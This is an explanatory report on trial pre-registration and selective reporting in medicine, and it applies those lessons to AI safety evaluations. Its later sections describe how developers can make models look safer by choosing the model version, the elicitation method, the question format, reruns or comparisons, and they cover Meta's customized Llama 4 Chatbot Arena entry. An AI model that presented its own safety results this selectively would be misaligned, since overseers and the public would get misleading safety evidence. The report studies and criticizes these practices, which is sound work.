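**ClinicalTrials.gov** is a public database that a 1997 law required the US National Institutes of Health to build, mainly so that seriously ill patients could find trials to join. Sponsors had to list what the experimental drug was for, who could take part, where, and whom to contact. Outsiders could learn from an entry that a trial existed, which they often couldn't find out any other way. But sponsors did not have to name a main measure, so nobody could use the entry to spot outcome switching. Registrations lagged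 at first, according to Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), who updated the antidepressant study under the same title.

Weeks after the GSK settlement, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members run some of the most prestigious medical journals, announced that they would stop publishing unregistered trials. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling patients after July 1, 2005, and researchers had until that September to register older ones. Each entry had to include the hypothesis, the treatment and its comparison, the primary and secondary outcome measures, the eligibility criteria, the planned number of patients, key dates and the funding source. The registry had to be free to search, open to anyone who wanted to register a trial, and run by a nonprofit, so a company's own website did not qualify.

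This was the first general rule that made a trial's planned main measure public before the trial began. Turner and colleagues note that the rate of registration rose by 73% in five months in 2005. The editors could impose the rule without any legal power because companies and researchers wanted the prestige of their journals. But they could not make a company register a trial it preferred not to publish, and they would not be able to make an AI developer register its evaluations, because developers publish their own model reports.

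In 2007, the US Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which made registration a legal duty whether or not anyone planned to publish. Sponsors had to register details including the study's design, its main and secondary measures, the planned number of participants and the expected completion date. The law also created a public database for results, so negative results could become public even if no journal accepted them. Sponsors had to enter how many participants started and finished, their basic characteristics, and the results on every main and secondary measure. From 2009, they also had to enter tables of side effects. The penalties look severe, but enforcement has been lax.

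The law didn't cover trials that had finished before it took effect, which left out much of the evidence on drugs already in use. The deadline for reporting results also depended on the drug's approval. A company that abandoned a drug after bad results had to register the trial but could keep the results to itself, much as under the GSK settlement. Those results can still matter to people who take similar drugs, and to researchers who might otherwise repeat a dangerous experiment.

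In 2016, US health officials used powers in the 2007 law to issue a final rule that extended results reporting to products the FDA had not approved, including abandoned ones. A sponsor still developing a product can ask for more time, but must normally report within three years of the last measurement of the main outcome. The rule also requires sponsors to submit the full protocol and statistical analysis plan with the results. Before this, an outsider could compare the reported main measure with the registered one but often couldn't tell how the sponsor had planned to analyze it, for instance how it would treat patients who dropped out. The public still sees the detailed plan only when the results come out. The registered measures are public earlier, and the registry keeps dated copies of each version, so outsiders can see late changes to them.

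Sponsors in the European Union had entered trials in an official database since 2004, but for years only regulators could see it. Under a 2014 EU regulation, sponsors apply for permission to run a drug trial through a single portal, and most of the application becomes public, so they can't lawfully start a trial without registering it. American sponsors have 21 days after enrolling their first patient to register a trial, and they don't have to register phase 1 trials.

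Within a year of the trial's end, the European sponsor must post a summary of the results and a version for laypeople, whatever the outcome. If the company has applied to sell the drug, it must also submit the full clinical study report, a much longer document, within 30 days after regulators decide or the company withdraws the application. A company can cite data from a newer trial in an EU trial application only if the trial was entered in a public registry before it began, wherever it took place. The regulation covers medicines, while other laws cover devices.

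### The antidepressant comparison, repeated

Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison of FDA files with journals for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 that way. Journals openly reported seven (47%) of the other 15 as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the update's count, or 8% by the original article's. Journals inflated the average effect of the newer drugs by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older ones. The inflation almost disappeared when the researchers included only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

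Six of the negative trials were never published. Two more appeared only in a single article that pooled them and handled dropouts differently from the planned main analysis. The pooled result was statistically significant, but it would not have been under the planned method.

The update's list of trials gives no public registry number for any of the six unpublished trials, and all 22 trials with a number were published in some form. Registration may have made it harder for companies to leave trials unpublished, but companies may also have been more willing to register trials they meant to publish, and some of the trials without numbers may date from before the rules. Turner and colleagues believe the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but they add that reporting might have improved substantially anyway because of the lawsuits and publicity that antidepressant trials had attracted.

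## Did registration reduce selective reporting?

Registration probably reduced selective reporting in medicine, but nobody can say by how much. Like the antidepressant comparison, other studies that find an improvement can't separate the effect of registration from the many other changes that happened at about the same time. The failures that remain are easier to measure, because a registry lets outsiders compare what researchers planned with what they reported.

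### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and blood-vessel disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main measure, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones.

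A heart trial produces many measurements, such as blood pressure and deaths. Before registration, researchers could look through them and present the most favorable one as the trial's main result. In 23% of the older articles, no main measure was specified. Of the 25 newer trials, 12 reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that if researchers had been free to lead with those findings, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

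They also consider other explanations for the drop. Unpublished trials probably don't account for it, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. Tougher comparisons don't explain it either, since about 60% of the older trials and 64% of the newer ones compared the drug with a placebo rather than an effective treatment. A shortage of good new drugs is also an unlikely explanation, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that others had already studied.

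Two rival explanations for the drop are harder to rule out. Routine heart care has improved, which leaves less room for an added treatment to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the newer trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the older ones. Every older trial was unregistered and every newer one was registered, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop.

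Their list of trials also gives reason for caution, because 18 of the 25 newer trials were first funded before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Most were therefore probably under way when researchers registered them. Registration could still have held these researchers to a main measure when they wrote up the results, but it had little chance to influence the trials' design.

The outcomes that trials measured also changed. About half of the older trials judged success by something short of illness or death, such as blood pressure or artery width, while only four of the newer ones did. This change explains at most part of the drop, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, the share showing a benefit still fell from roughly seven of 14 to one of 21.

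A low success rate is also fairly normal for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* looked at 120 of them across medicine and found a significant benefit on the main measure in 33 (28%).

### When the drug's maker pays

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) holds the drugs constant more effectively by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs, which often have different funders. For example, Wyeth sold the antidepressant Effexor, and its rival Eli Lilly sold Prozac. Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

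Oostrom extended this comparison to double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. On average, a drug outperformed the placebo or weaker drug in its trial by 0.35 standard deviations. When the drug's maker was involved, the advantage was 0.17 standard deviations larger than when the same drug was tested against the same alternative without the maker. Because the treatments were the same, this difference can't be explained by companies testing better drugs or picking weaker competitors.

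The company could have designed the trial to favor its drug or published selectively. Oostrom found little sign of favorable design. Trials with and without the maker's involvement were similar in number of patients, length, dose and severity of illness, and adjusting for these hardly changed the result. However, the data left out some features of the trials, such as how closely doctors monitored their patients.

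The evidence of selective publication was clearer. A sponsored drug's trial was more likely to be published if the drug had done well, while the link between results and publication was weak for drugs without a sponsor. Including Oostrom's data on 77 unpublished trials reduced the sponsor's advantage by 20%.

Many more trials must be missing, because Oostrom's data included results for only 23% of 163 similar antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If there were four trials for every one in the data, and the missing ones resembled the known unpublished ones, the sponsor's advantage would shrink by about 90%. This rough calculation counts each known unpublished trial 19 times.

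The sponsor's advantage was much smaller in newer and registered trials:

| Trials | Extra advantage for a sponsored drug, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Published up to 2005 | 0.22 |
| Published after 2005 | 0.07 |
| Not registered | 0.19 |
| Registered | 0.00 |

The difference between the two periods is statistically significant, but the difference between registered and unregistered trials meets only a looser standard of significance. Registered trials were also about ten years newer on average, so both comparisons are largely between new and old trials. The advantage kept falling after the 2007 US law on reporting trial results, and Oostrom says it is difficult to separate the effect of registration from the effects of that law and of changing norms.

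This is still stronger evidence than the heart trials provide, because the drugs stay the same. But it covers only trials whose results Oostrom could find. If the missing results are as unfavorable as those of the known unpublished trials, these drugs are less effective than the available evidence suggests.

### Registering one measure and publishing another

Registration doesn't stop researchers from switching measures. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) checked 323 articles on trials in heart, joint and digestive diseases. The articles were published in 2008, three years after the journal editors' rule took effect. Only 147 of the trials had been registered adequately, that is, before the trial ended and with a clear main measure. In 46 of those 147 (31%), the article's main measure differed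 from the registered one. Mathieu and colleagues could assess the effect of the change in 23 of the 46, and in 19 of those it favored a statistically significant result.

A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a measure that turned out not to work or a vague registry entry. But innocent changes should make results look worse about as often as better, and 19 out of 23 is far from an even split.

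Later reviews show that the problem is still common. *Estimating the Prevalence of Discrepancies between Study Registrations and Publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023) combined earlier comparisons. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one mismatch in their main measures, based on data from 6,314 studies, almost all of them clinical. For secondary measures, the estimate was 50% to 75%. The rates varied widely between reviews, and many of the studies are old, so these figures can't show whether practice has improved since 2009.

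*COMPare: a prospective cohort study correcting and monitoring 58 misreported trials in real time* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether journals would correct mismatches between planned and reported measures when someone pointed them out. For six weeks, the researchers checked every new trial in five leading medical journals against its protocol, or against its registry entry if no protocol from before the trial was public. On average, the articles on these 67 trials correctly reported 76% of the planned main measures and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five new measures per trial without saying that they were new.

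The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the 67 trials (87%). That percentage overstates how often researchers switched the main measure, because an undeclared change to a secondary measure could also prompt a letter. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days. Individual journals published anywhere from none to all of the letters they received.

All five journals had endorsed reporting standards that require authors to declare such changes. Their editors required registration and could have checked the registry entries before accepting the articles, but often did not. In its exchanges with the editors, COMPare found widespread misunderstandings about what correct reporting involves. Readers who saw a registration number in one of these articles therefore could not assume that anyone had compared the article with the plan.

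### Results that never arrive

A registered trial can also have no reported results. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) identified 4,209 trials that US rules required to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of these trials and, counting late reports, for 63.8%, which left 1,523 without results. The share reported on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

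Newer figures from the United States and Europe show large gaps too. They cover different groups of trials, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Trials that owed results | Reported on time | Reported at all |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2019 (DeVito and colleagues) | 41% | 64% |
| United States, 2026 (FDA's estimate) | Not given | 70% |
| United States, 2026 (independent tracker) | Not given | 78.5% |
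| European Union, first 234 trials due under the new rules (Bruckner) | 50% | 58% |

The FDA published its estimate after emailing more than 2,200 companies and researchers in March 2026 about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results. The higher US figure comes from a tracking tool cited by the campaign group TranspariMED in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*. The two figures differ partly because it is hard to tell which trials the law covers. According to TranspariMED, the FDA has to check each trial's files to find out.

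The European figures come from Bruckner, the group's founder. His *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* reports that of 234 trials whose results were due, 116 had results on time, 20 had them late, and 98 had no substantive results. His team also found 47 documents filed as results that didn't report all the main measures or didn't state how many people had taken part. In some cases the team couldn't tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. Bruckner suspects that researchers could upload any document because regulators never looked inside the files.

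Even these counts may be too generous, because they rely on dates and status labels that sponsors enter themselves. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites evidence that some researchers left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results.

Results can go missing for reasons other than hiding bad news. DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate, with 31% reporting on time. The French drug bulletin Prescrire reports a wider gap in *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). Within three years, registries had results for 69% of private-sector trials completed in France in 2021 and 21% of public-sector ones.

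TranspariMED considers deliberate concealment less of a problem in universities, where reporting a failed treatment does little for a researcher's career. Experience and staff also seem to matter. In DeVito and colleagues' data, the odds of reporting results were 17 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for the smallest sponsors, after adjustment for other differences.

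Once a trial was overdue, however, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. The company trials still missing may therefore include more results that somebody wanted to hide, although DeVito and colleagues didn't examine what the missing results would have shown.

### Eight notices and no fines

DeVito and colleagues attribute poor compliance to a lack of enforcement. The FDA sent 232 preliminary notices between 2013 and April 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. In mid-2026, the agency's public table, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, listed only eight of the formal notices that can lead to a fine, and no fines. In October, the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack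 of trial data*).

The FDA can decide whether to impose fines. It refused a petition to impose them from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a student-founded campaign group, but agreed to make its preliminary notices public, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

European regulators have also relied on persuasion so far. In *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and its partners list email reminders, better guidance, and tools that track missing results in each country. They promise to include the number of trials with results in their quarterly reports by the end of 2026.

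Reminders to report results may work better than critics expect. TranspariMED says that nudges from European regulators have repeatedly raised reporting rates, and it expects the FDA's emails to prompt sponsors to report hundreds of missing results. It also quotes law professor Christopher Morten, who feared that the emails would be "more symbolic than substantive". The US reporting rate seems to have risen since 2019 without any fines, although part of the rise may come from sponsors filing old results.

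### What registries show about side effects

When sponsors do file results, the registry entry often covers harms more fully than the journal article. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov and Published in Journals* (Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues, 2013) examined a sample of 594 drug trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Half had no journal article. Among 202 trials with both, the registry fully reported serious side effects, such as those that put a patient in the hospital, for 99% of trials, and the articles did so for 63%.

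Hartung, Zarin and colleagues (2014) compared trial results in the ClinicalTrials.gov registry with those in journal articles in *Reporting Discrepancies Between the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database and Peer-Reviewed Publications*. In 38 of 110 trials, the number of patients with serious side effects differed between the two, and in 33 of those 38 the registry's number was higher. The registry listed serious side effects for 84 trials, but the articles for 11 of them didn't mention such effects, and the articles for another five reported that there had been none.

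A journal article can cover side effects in one sentence, but ClinicalTrials.gov requires the sponsor to fill in a table with a row for each serious side effect and a column for each group of patients. Filling in the table doesn't guarantee that the numbers are right, as the heart attacks missing from GSK's rosiglitazone summaries showed.

These comparisons also cover only trials whose sponsors filed results, and those sponsors may be more open in general than sponsors that file nothing.

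### Journals that decide before seeing the results

Some psychology journals have gone further than medical ones by offering Registered Reports. They review a study's question and methods before the researchers collect data, and if the plan is good, they promise to publish the article whatever the results.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology articles. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

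The ordinary literature's 96% success rate is hard to believe. Even if psychologists tested only true hypotheses, and each study had a 90% chance of detecting the effect, only 90% of studies would succeed. Most psychology studies have a lower chance than that. Researchers must therefore be leaving out many failures or turning them into successes.

Selective reporting may not explain the whole gap of 52 percentage points. Researchers choose which format to use, and guaranteed publication is most attractive to those who expect a null result. More than half of the Registered Reports were replications, which researchers often run because they doubt the original finding. But Scheel and colleagues found that the success rate was still only 50% among the 30 that weren't replications.

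The format combines a public plan, early criticism from reviewers and guaranteed publication, so the comparison can't show how much each one contributes. Guaranteed publication has an obvious role, though, because it removes the researchers' main reason to hide a null result and prevents the journal from rejecting a paper for having one.

### Registration with and without an analysis plan

In economics, researchers can register an experiment without saying much about how they will analyze it. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) could therefore study registration separately from detailed analysis plans in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* They collected 15,992 test statistics from randomized experiments published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. A test statistic measures how far a result lies from what chance alone would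 usually produce, and economists conventionally call a result significant if its test statistic passes a certain cutoff.

P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. If researchers do this, too many published results will be barely significant and too few will narrowly miss significance. Brodeur and colleagues found no meaningful difference in this pattern between registered and unregistered experiments, but registered experiments with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking.

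Careful researchers may be more likely to write complete plans and less likely to search for significant results, so the plans may not account for all of the apparent benefit. This difference between researchers is less likely to explain why registration alone made no visible difference, because if careful researchers also register more often, registration should have looked more effective than it is.

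A short registry entry may limit selective reporting more in medicine than in economics because medical researchers have fewer options for measuring outcomes. Most depression trials use one of a few standard scales, so requiring researchers to name the scale and the date of measurement removes much of their choice. Oostrom notes that economics has fewer conventional outcome measures. An economist who registers an experiment on "household welfare" can still choose among income, spending, savings, health and many ways of combining them.

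### A paper about rigor loses its main claim

A public plan is also useful for catching mistakes by its own supporters. In *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) reported that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and then tried to replicate them, succeeding 86% of the time. They credited practices meant to increase rigor, including large samples and pre-registration. Several of them were leading advocates of reform.

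Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, compared the paper with the project's public records. They found that the laboratories had registered individual studies, but nobody had registered the overall analysis behind the claim in the title, although the paper said it was registered. The project's original question was whether effects shrink as researchers repeat an experiment.

*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. In its notice, the journal also raised concerns that the authors had chosen measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and that the reporting was incomplete. The authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about pre-registration, but disputed the other concerns.

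The retraction shows how much the label "preregistered" can hide when a project has many parts. Reviewers and editors had accepted the claim of preregistration, and critics could refute it only because they had access to the project's time-stamped files. The retraction doesn't show that the 16 effects are false or that the replications failed.

### What is pre-registration for?

Some critics think that even an honest registration achieves little. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the connection between the theory and the prediction being tested. A psychologist might register the prediction that people who sit up straight will solve more puzzles, on the theory that posture raises confidence. Many other theories could explain that result, and if it doesn't appear, the psychologist can blame the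 puzzles instead of the theory. Registering the prediction in advance doesn't fix either problem.

Szollosi and colleagues also see little reason to accept the more modest claim that writing a plan makes researchers think harder and so leads to better theories. Someone with a poor theory, they argue, can fill in the form as easily as someone with a good one.

In *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science*, Lakens (2019) had argued that registration has a different purpose, which is to let other people judge how severe a test was. A test is severe if it would probably have exposed the claim as false if the claim were false, an idea Lakens takes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. Lakens agrees that registration doesn't make a study better.

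Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure. If the researcher looks at 20 unrelated measures and reports the best, the chance rises to 64%. With a registered plan, the reader can see which of these tests the drug passed.

The two positions are closer than they sound. A severe test of a badly chosen prediction isn't worth much, and a good theory doesn't help readers who can't tell whether its author reported only the one test in 20 that supported it. Similarly, registering a quiz about viruses doesn't make the quiz a good measure of whether an AI model could help somebody build a weapon, but registration can show that the developer didn't choose the quiz after seeing the scores.

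### Which parts did the work?

The evidence that registration reduces selective reporting is weakest when registration consists only of a public entry. Such entries made no visible difference to p-hacking in economics, but they do let outsiders count unreported studies. DeVito and colleagues could name the sponsors of 1,523 unreported trials only because those sponsors had registered the trials.

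The economics results suggest that specific plans helped more. In medicine, 12 of the newer heart trials reported a benefit on a measure other than their main one, but most of them still counted as null. The most direct explanation is that the trials had named their main measure in advance. But specific plans depend on somebody checking them, and in medicine the checking has often been left to volunteers, who wrote to journals years after the editors' rule took effect.

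Few trials name a rare harm as their main outcome, so compulsory results tables probably did more than advance registration to reduce selective reporting of side effects, as they had with rosiglitazone.

Rules worked fastest when someone could withhold something researchers wanted. Registration jumped within months when editors refused to publish unregistered trials, but many results went unreported under the threat of large fines that the responsible agency never imposed. Sponsors have done better with studies that the FDA asks for when it approves a drug. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, reports that sponsors completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs, and that the vast majority of the results became public. These sponsors have a product on the market and will have to deal with the FDA again.

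## How can AI safety results be selected, and is there evidence that they are?

Developers can influence a safety result at every stage of a test, and some of their choices can move a score by 20 points or more. Outsiders have documented selective presentation on capability benchmarks, where a high score helps to sell a model. In reports on safety tests, they have mostly found missing information. Selective presentation could explain these gaps, but so could haste, secrecy or a different idea of what readers need. Researchers also have no equivalent of the FDA's files to compare the model reports against.

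### From the model to the published score

Developers want low scores on tests of dangerous ability, such as hacking, and high scores on tests of good behavior, such as avoiding social bias. They make roughly the same series of choices for both kinds of test, and nearly every choice that makes a model look safer could also have an innocent reason.

| Choice | What would make a model look safer | An innocent reason for doing the same |
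|---|---|---|
| Tests | Report only the tests that went well | The others broke or measured the wrong thing |
| Model version | Test only the version with safeguards | Customers will use that version |
| Elicitation | Allow one try and few tools | More tries take time and money |
| Question format and tools | Use the format that gives the better score | That format is easier to score |
| Scoring | Count a refusal as a lack of ability | The model did fail to answer |
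| Reruns | Repeat a bad run and report the better one | The bad run had a technical fault |
| Comparison | Compare with a more dangerous model, or with nothing | Testing human experts is expensive |
| Publication | Publish late or leave out details | The details could help an attacker |

The choice of which version of a model to test is especially important when the model has safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should test a model before adding safeguards, to measure its dangerous abilities, and again afterward, to find out whether the safeguards work. Suppose one model can answer only 15 of 100 questions about weapons. Another can answer 70, but its safeguards make it refuse most of them, so it also scores 15. If the developers publish only the scores with safeguards, the models look equally harmless, although the second becomes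 far more dangerous once someone gets around its safeguards. If they publish only the scores without safeguards, readers can't tell whether the safeguards work.

The position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen et al., 2025) argues that policymakers need results from both before and after safety mitigations to make informed decisions. Bowen and colleagues tried this approach on OpenAI's GPT-4o and found both high ability and high compliance with dangerous requests. They call the exercise a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation.

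Elicitation can change a score more than the choice of version. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critical review from June 2025, gives several examples. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set of tasks the score rose from 5% to 100%. On part of another research test, Anthropic got 0.21 from one version of its Claude Sonnet model and 0.24 from the next, but METR had already got 0.51 from the older version. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

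The format of a question can hide progress between two models. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a virology test made by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. OpenAI asked the models to pick one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that when SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. But SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so the episode isn't evidence that OpenAI chose the format to hide a gain. On another test, OpenAI made the questions harder by removing the answer options and explained the change clearly.

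A developer can exploit chance by running a test several times and reporting the lowest score as if it came from the only run, which makes the model look less capable than it is. If the test's random error has a standard deviation of three points, the lowest of five runs will on average be about 3.5 points below the model's true score.

A score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with other Gemini models on six chemistry and biology tests but gave no scores for human experts. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. McCaslin and colleagues mention companies that compared their models with competitors' outdated scores.

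Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* cautions that exaggerated claims can also be honest mistakes, because it is hard to know how well a model performs. It describes PaLM, an older Google model that many people now consider worse than the even older GPT-3.5 for most purposes. One important reason is that asking a model to reason step by step usually improves its answers but often made PaLM's worse. Readers who trusted Google's press release would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

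The timing of publication matters because people can't act on results they haven't seen. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. With AI models, a delay of weeks can be enough to make results too late to inform the decision to release a model.

### How far can these choices move a score?

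*Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras of Harvard, gives the most detailed measurements of the effects such choices can have. He tested the February 2026 versions of six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek's V3.2 and Mistral's Large 2. The models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, which covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

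Each model took the tests in four setups. In the first, it answered directly. In the second, it could reason in steps and use simple tools, such as a calculator. In the third, another copy of the model criticized its answer. The fourth, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, gave them to separate copies of the model, and combined their answers. After exclusions, there were 60,112 scored responses.

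The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when they answered directly. The rate was 0.8 percentage points lower with either tools or a critic, which was within the registered margin of two points. With map-reduce it was 7.3 points lower, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Much of that drop may come from the measurement, because most of the copies that worked on parts of a question never saw its multiple-choice options. When Gringras gave the options back to five models on 200 questions, four recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing.

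The averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average for all models hardly moved. A developer could truthfully report that average for a product built on either model, but customers would learn almost nothing from it about how the product behaves.

Gringras then ran a separate, smaller experiment on question format. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. They answered each version once directly and once through a setup that gave the whole question to three copies of the model and combined their answers, for a total of 4,400 responses. He fixed the design before collecting the data but did not register it.

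| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of answers that resist it) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Common misconceptions (share of true answers) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias (share of unbiased answers) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (comparison test) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (comparison test) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

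Format therefore shifted the three safety scores by about 5 to 20 points and changed which model came first. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus 57% to 42% in multiple choice, but Opus led 75% to 60% in open-ended answers. OpenAI and Anthropic could each have published an accurate table ranking its own model first.

Part of each gap may come from the scoring, because a program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. The gaps therefore don't show that the models behave more safely when they answer freely.

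In the main study, Gringras also checked how five exploratory findings would have changed under a cruder keyword rule, which looks for words typical of refusals. The rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. An apparent 28.6-point drop in one measure of agreement disappeared when an AI judge scored the same responses, and an apparent 14.2-point drop for DeepSeek became a 3.6-point rise. Only the reduction in unnecessary refusals from map-reduce was similar under both methods, at 15.3 points with the keyword rule and 13.7 with the judge.

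Large effects were more robust to such changes than small ones. Gringras repeated the main analysis in 18 ways, varying which benchmarks and models to include and how to treat unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18. The result for the critic setup was less stable. The main analysis showed a slight decline in safety, but 74% of the analyses in a wider exploratory set showed a significant improvement.

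Gringras tested bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, but not dangerous abilities such as helping with weapons, where the shifts may be larger or smaller. The study measures what a developer could do with these choices and does not measure what developers have done.

### What the registration recorded

The study also shows how a researcher can correct a mistake in a public plan. Gringras registered 500 questions that he believed would test sycophancy. After he began collecting data, he realized that they instead tested factual knowledge about AI, such as whether the model uses a certain technical component. He filed an addendum that replaced them with 500 questions in which a user states an opinion and the model may or may not agree.

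A researcher could get rid of an unwelcome result by replacing a benchmark midway. This study kept the old questions as a comparison test and published their results, so readers can check for this. Map-reduce changed the average score by −0.8 points on the old questions and +0.4 on the new ones, so the replacement can't explain the overall drop of 7.3 points.

The registration also specified that an AI judge would score the refusal benchmark. An earlier version of the paper used the keyword rule instead, and the current version returns to the registered method. Anyone who compared the earlier version with the registration could have noticed the change.

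Gringras also departed from his plan by adding a sixth model, replacing the planned statistical model with a different one, and mistakenly giving the more complex setups half the planned text limit. He had promised new questions for a second registered experiment, but all 600 also appeared in the main study, and he did not run the registered tests. He therefore presents that experiment's results as descriptive.

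He reports that the data supported only one of the plan's four predictions about individual benchmarks. He also discloses that he built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. When Opus is excluded from the analysis, the map-reduce effect shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the two small effects are no longer statistically significant.

### Llama 4 and its private versions

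The clearest documented case of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, ranks models by these votes. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version it had entered in the Arena was different from the one the public could download.

In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized its entry to appeal to human voters. LMArena then tested the public version, which placed behind older models such as GPT-4o, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*.

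Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defense that the Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customized models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that a Meta vice president also denied rumors of inflated scores, but those rumors were about training the models on test questions, a different accusation.

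In early 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun had recently said he'd had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama, so his account is probably secondhand. He was also leaving on bad terms. But the evidence that the Arena entry differed from the public model doesn't depend on his account.

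Meta had also tested many other versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tracked unnamed models in the Arena from January to March 2025 and attributed 27 to Meta and 10 to Google. It found another 16 from Meta on the Arena's separate image leaderboard. LMArena publishes scores only for models that companies release, so the public never saw the others' scores.

Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know whether Meta released its highest scorer. To measure how much a company might gain by choosing its highest scorer, they entered two identical copies of a model in the Arena without telling LMArena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

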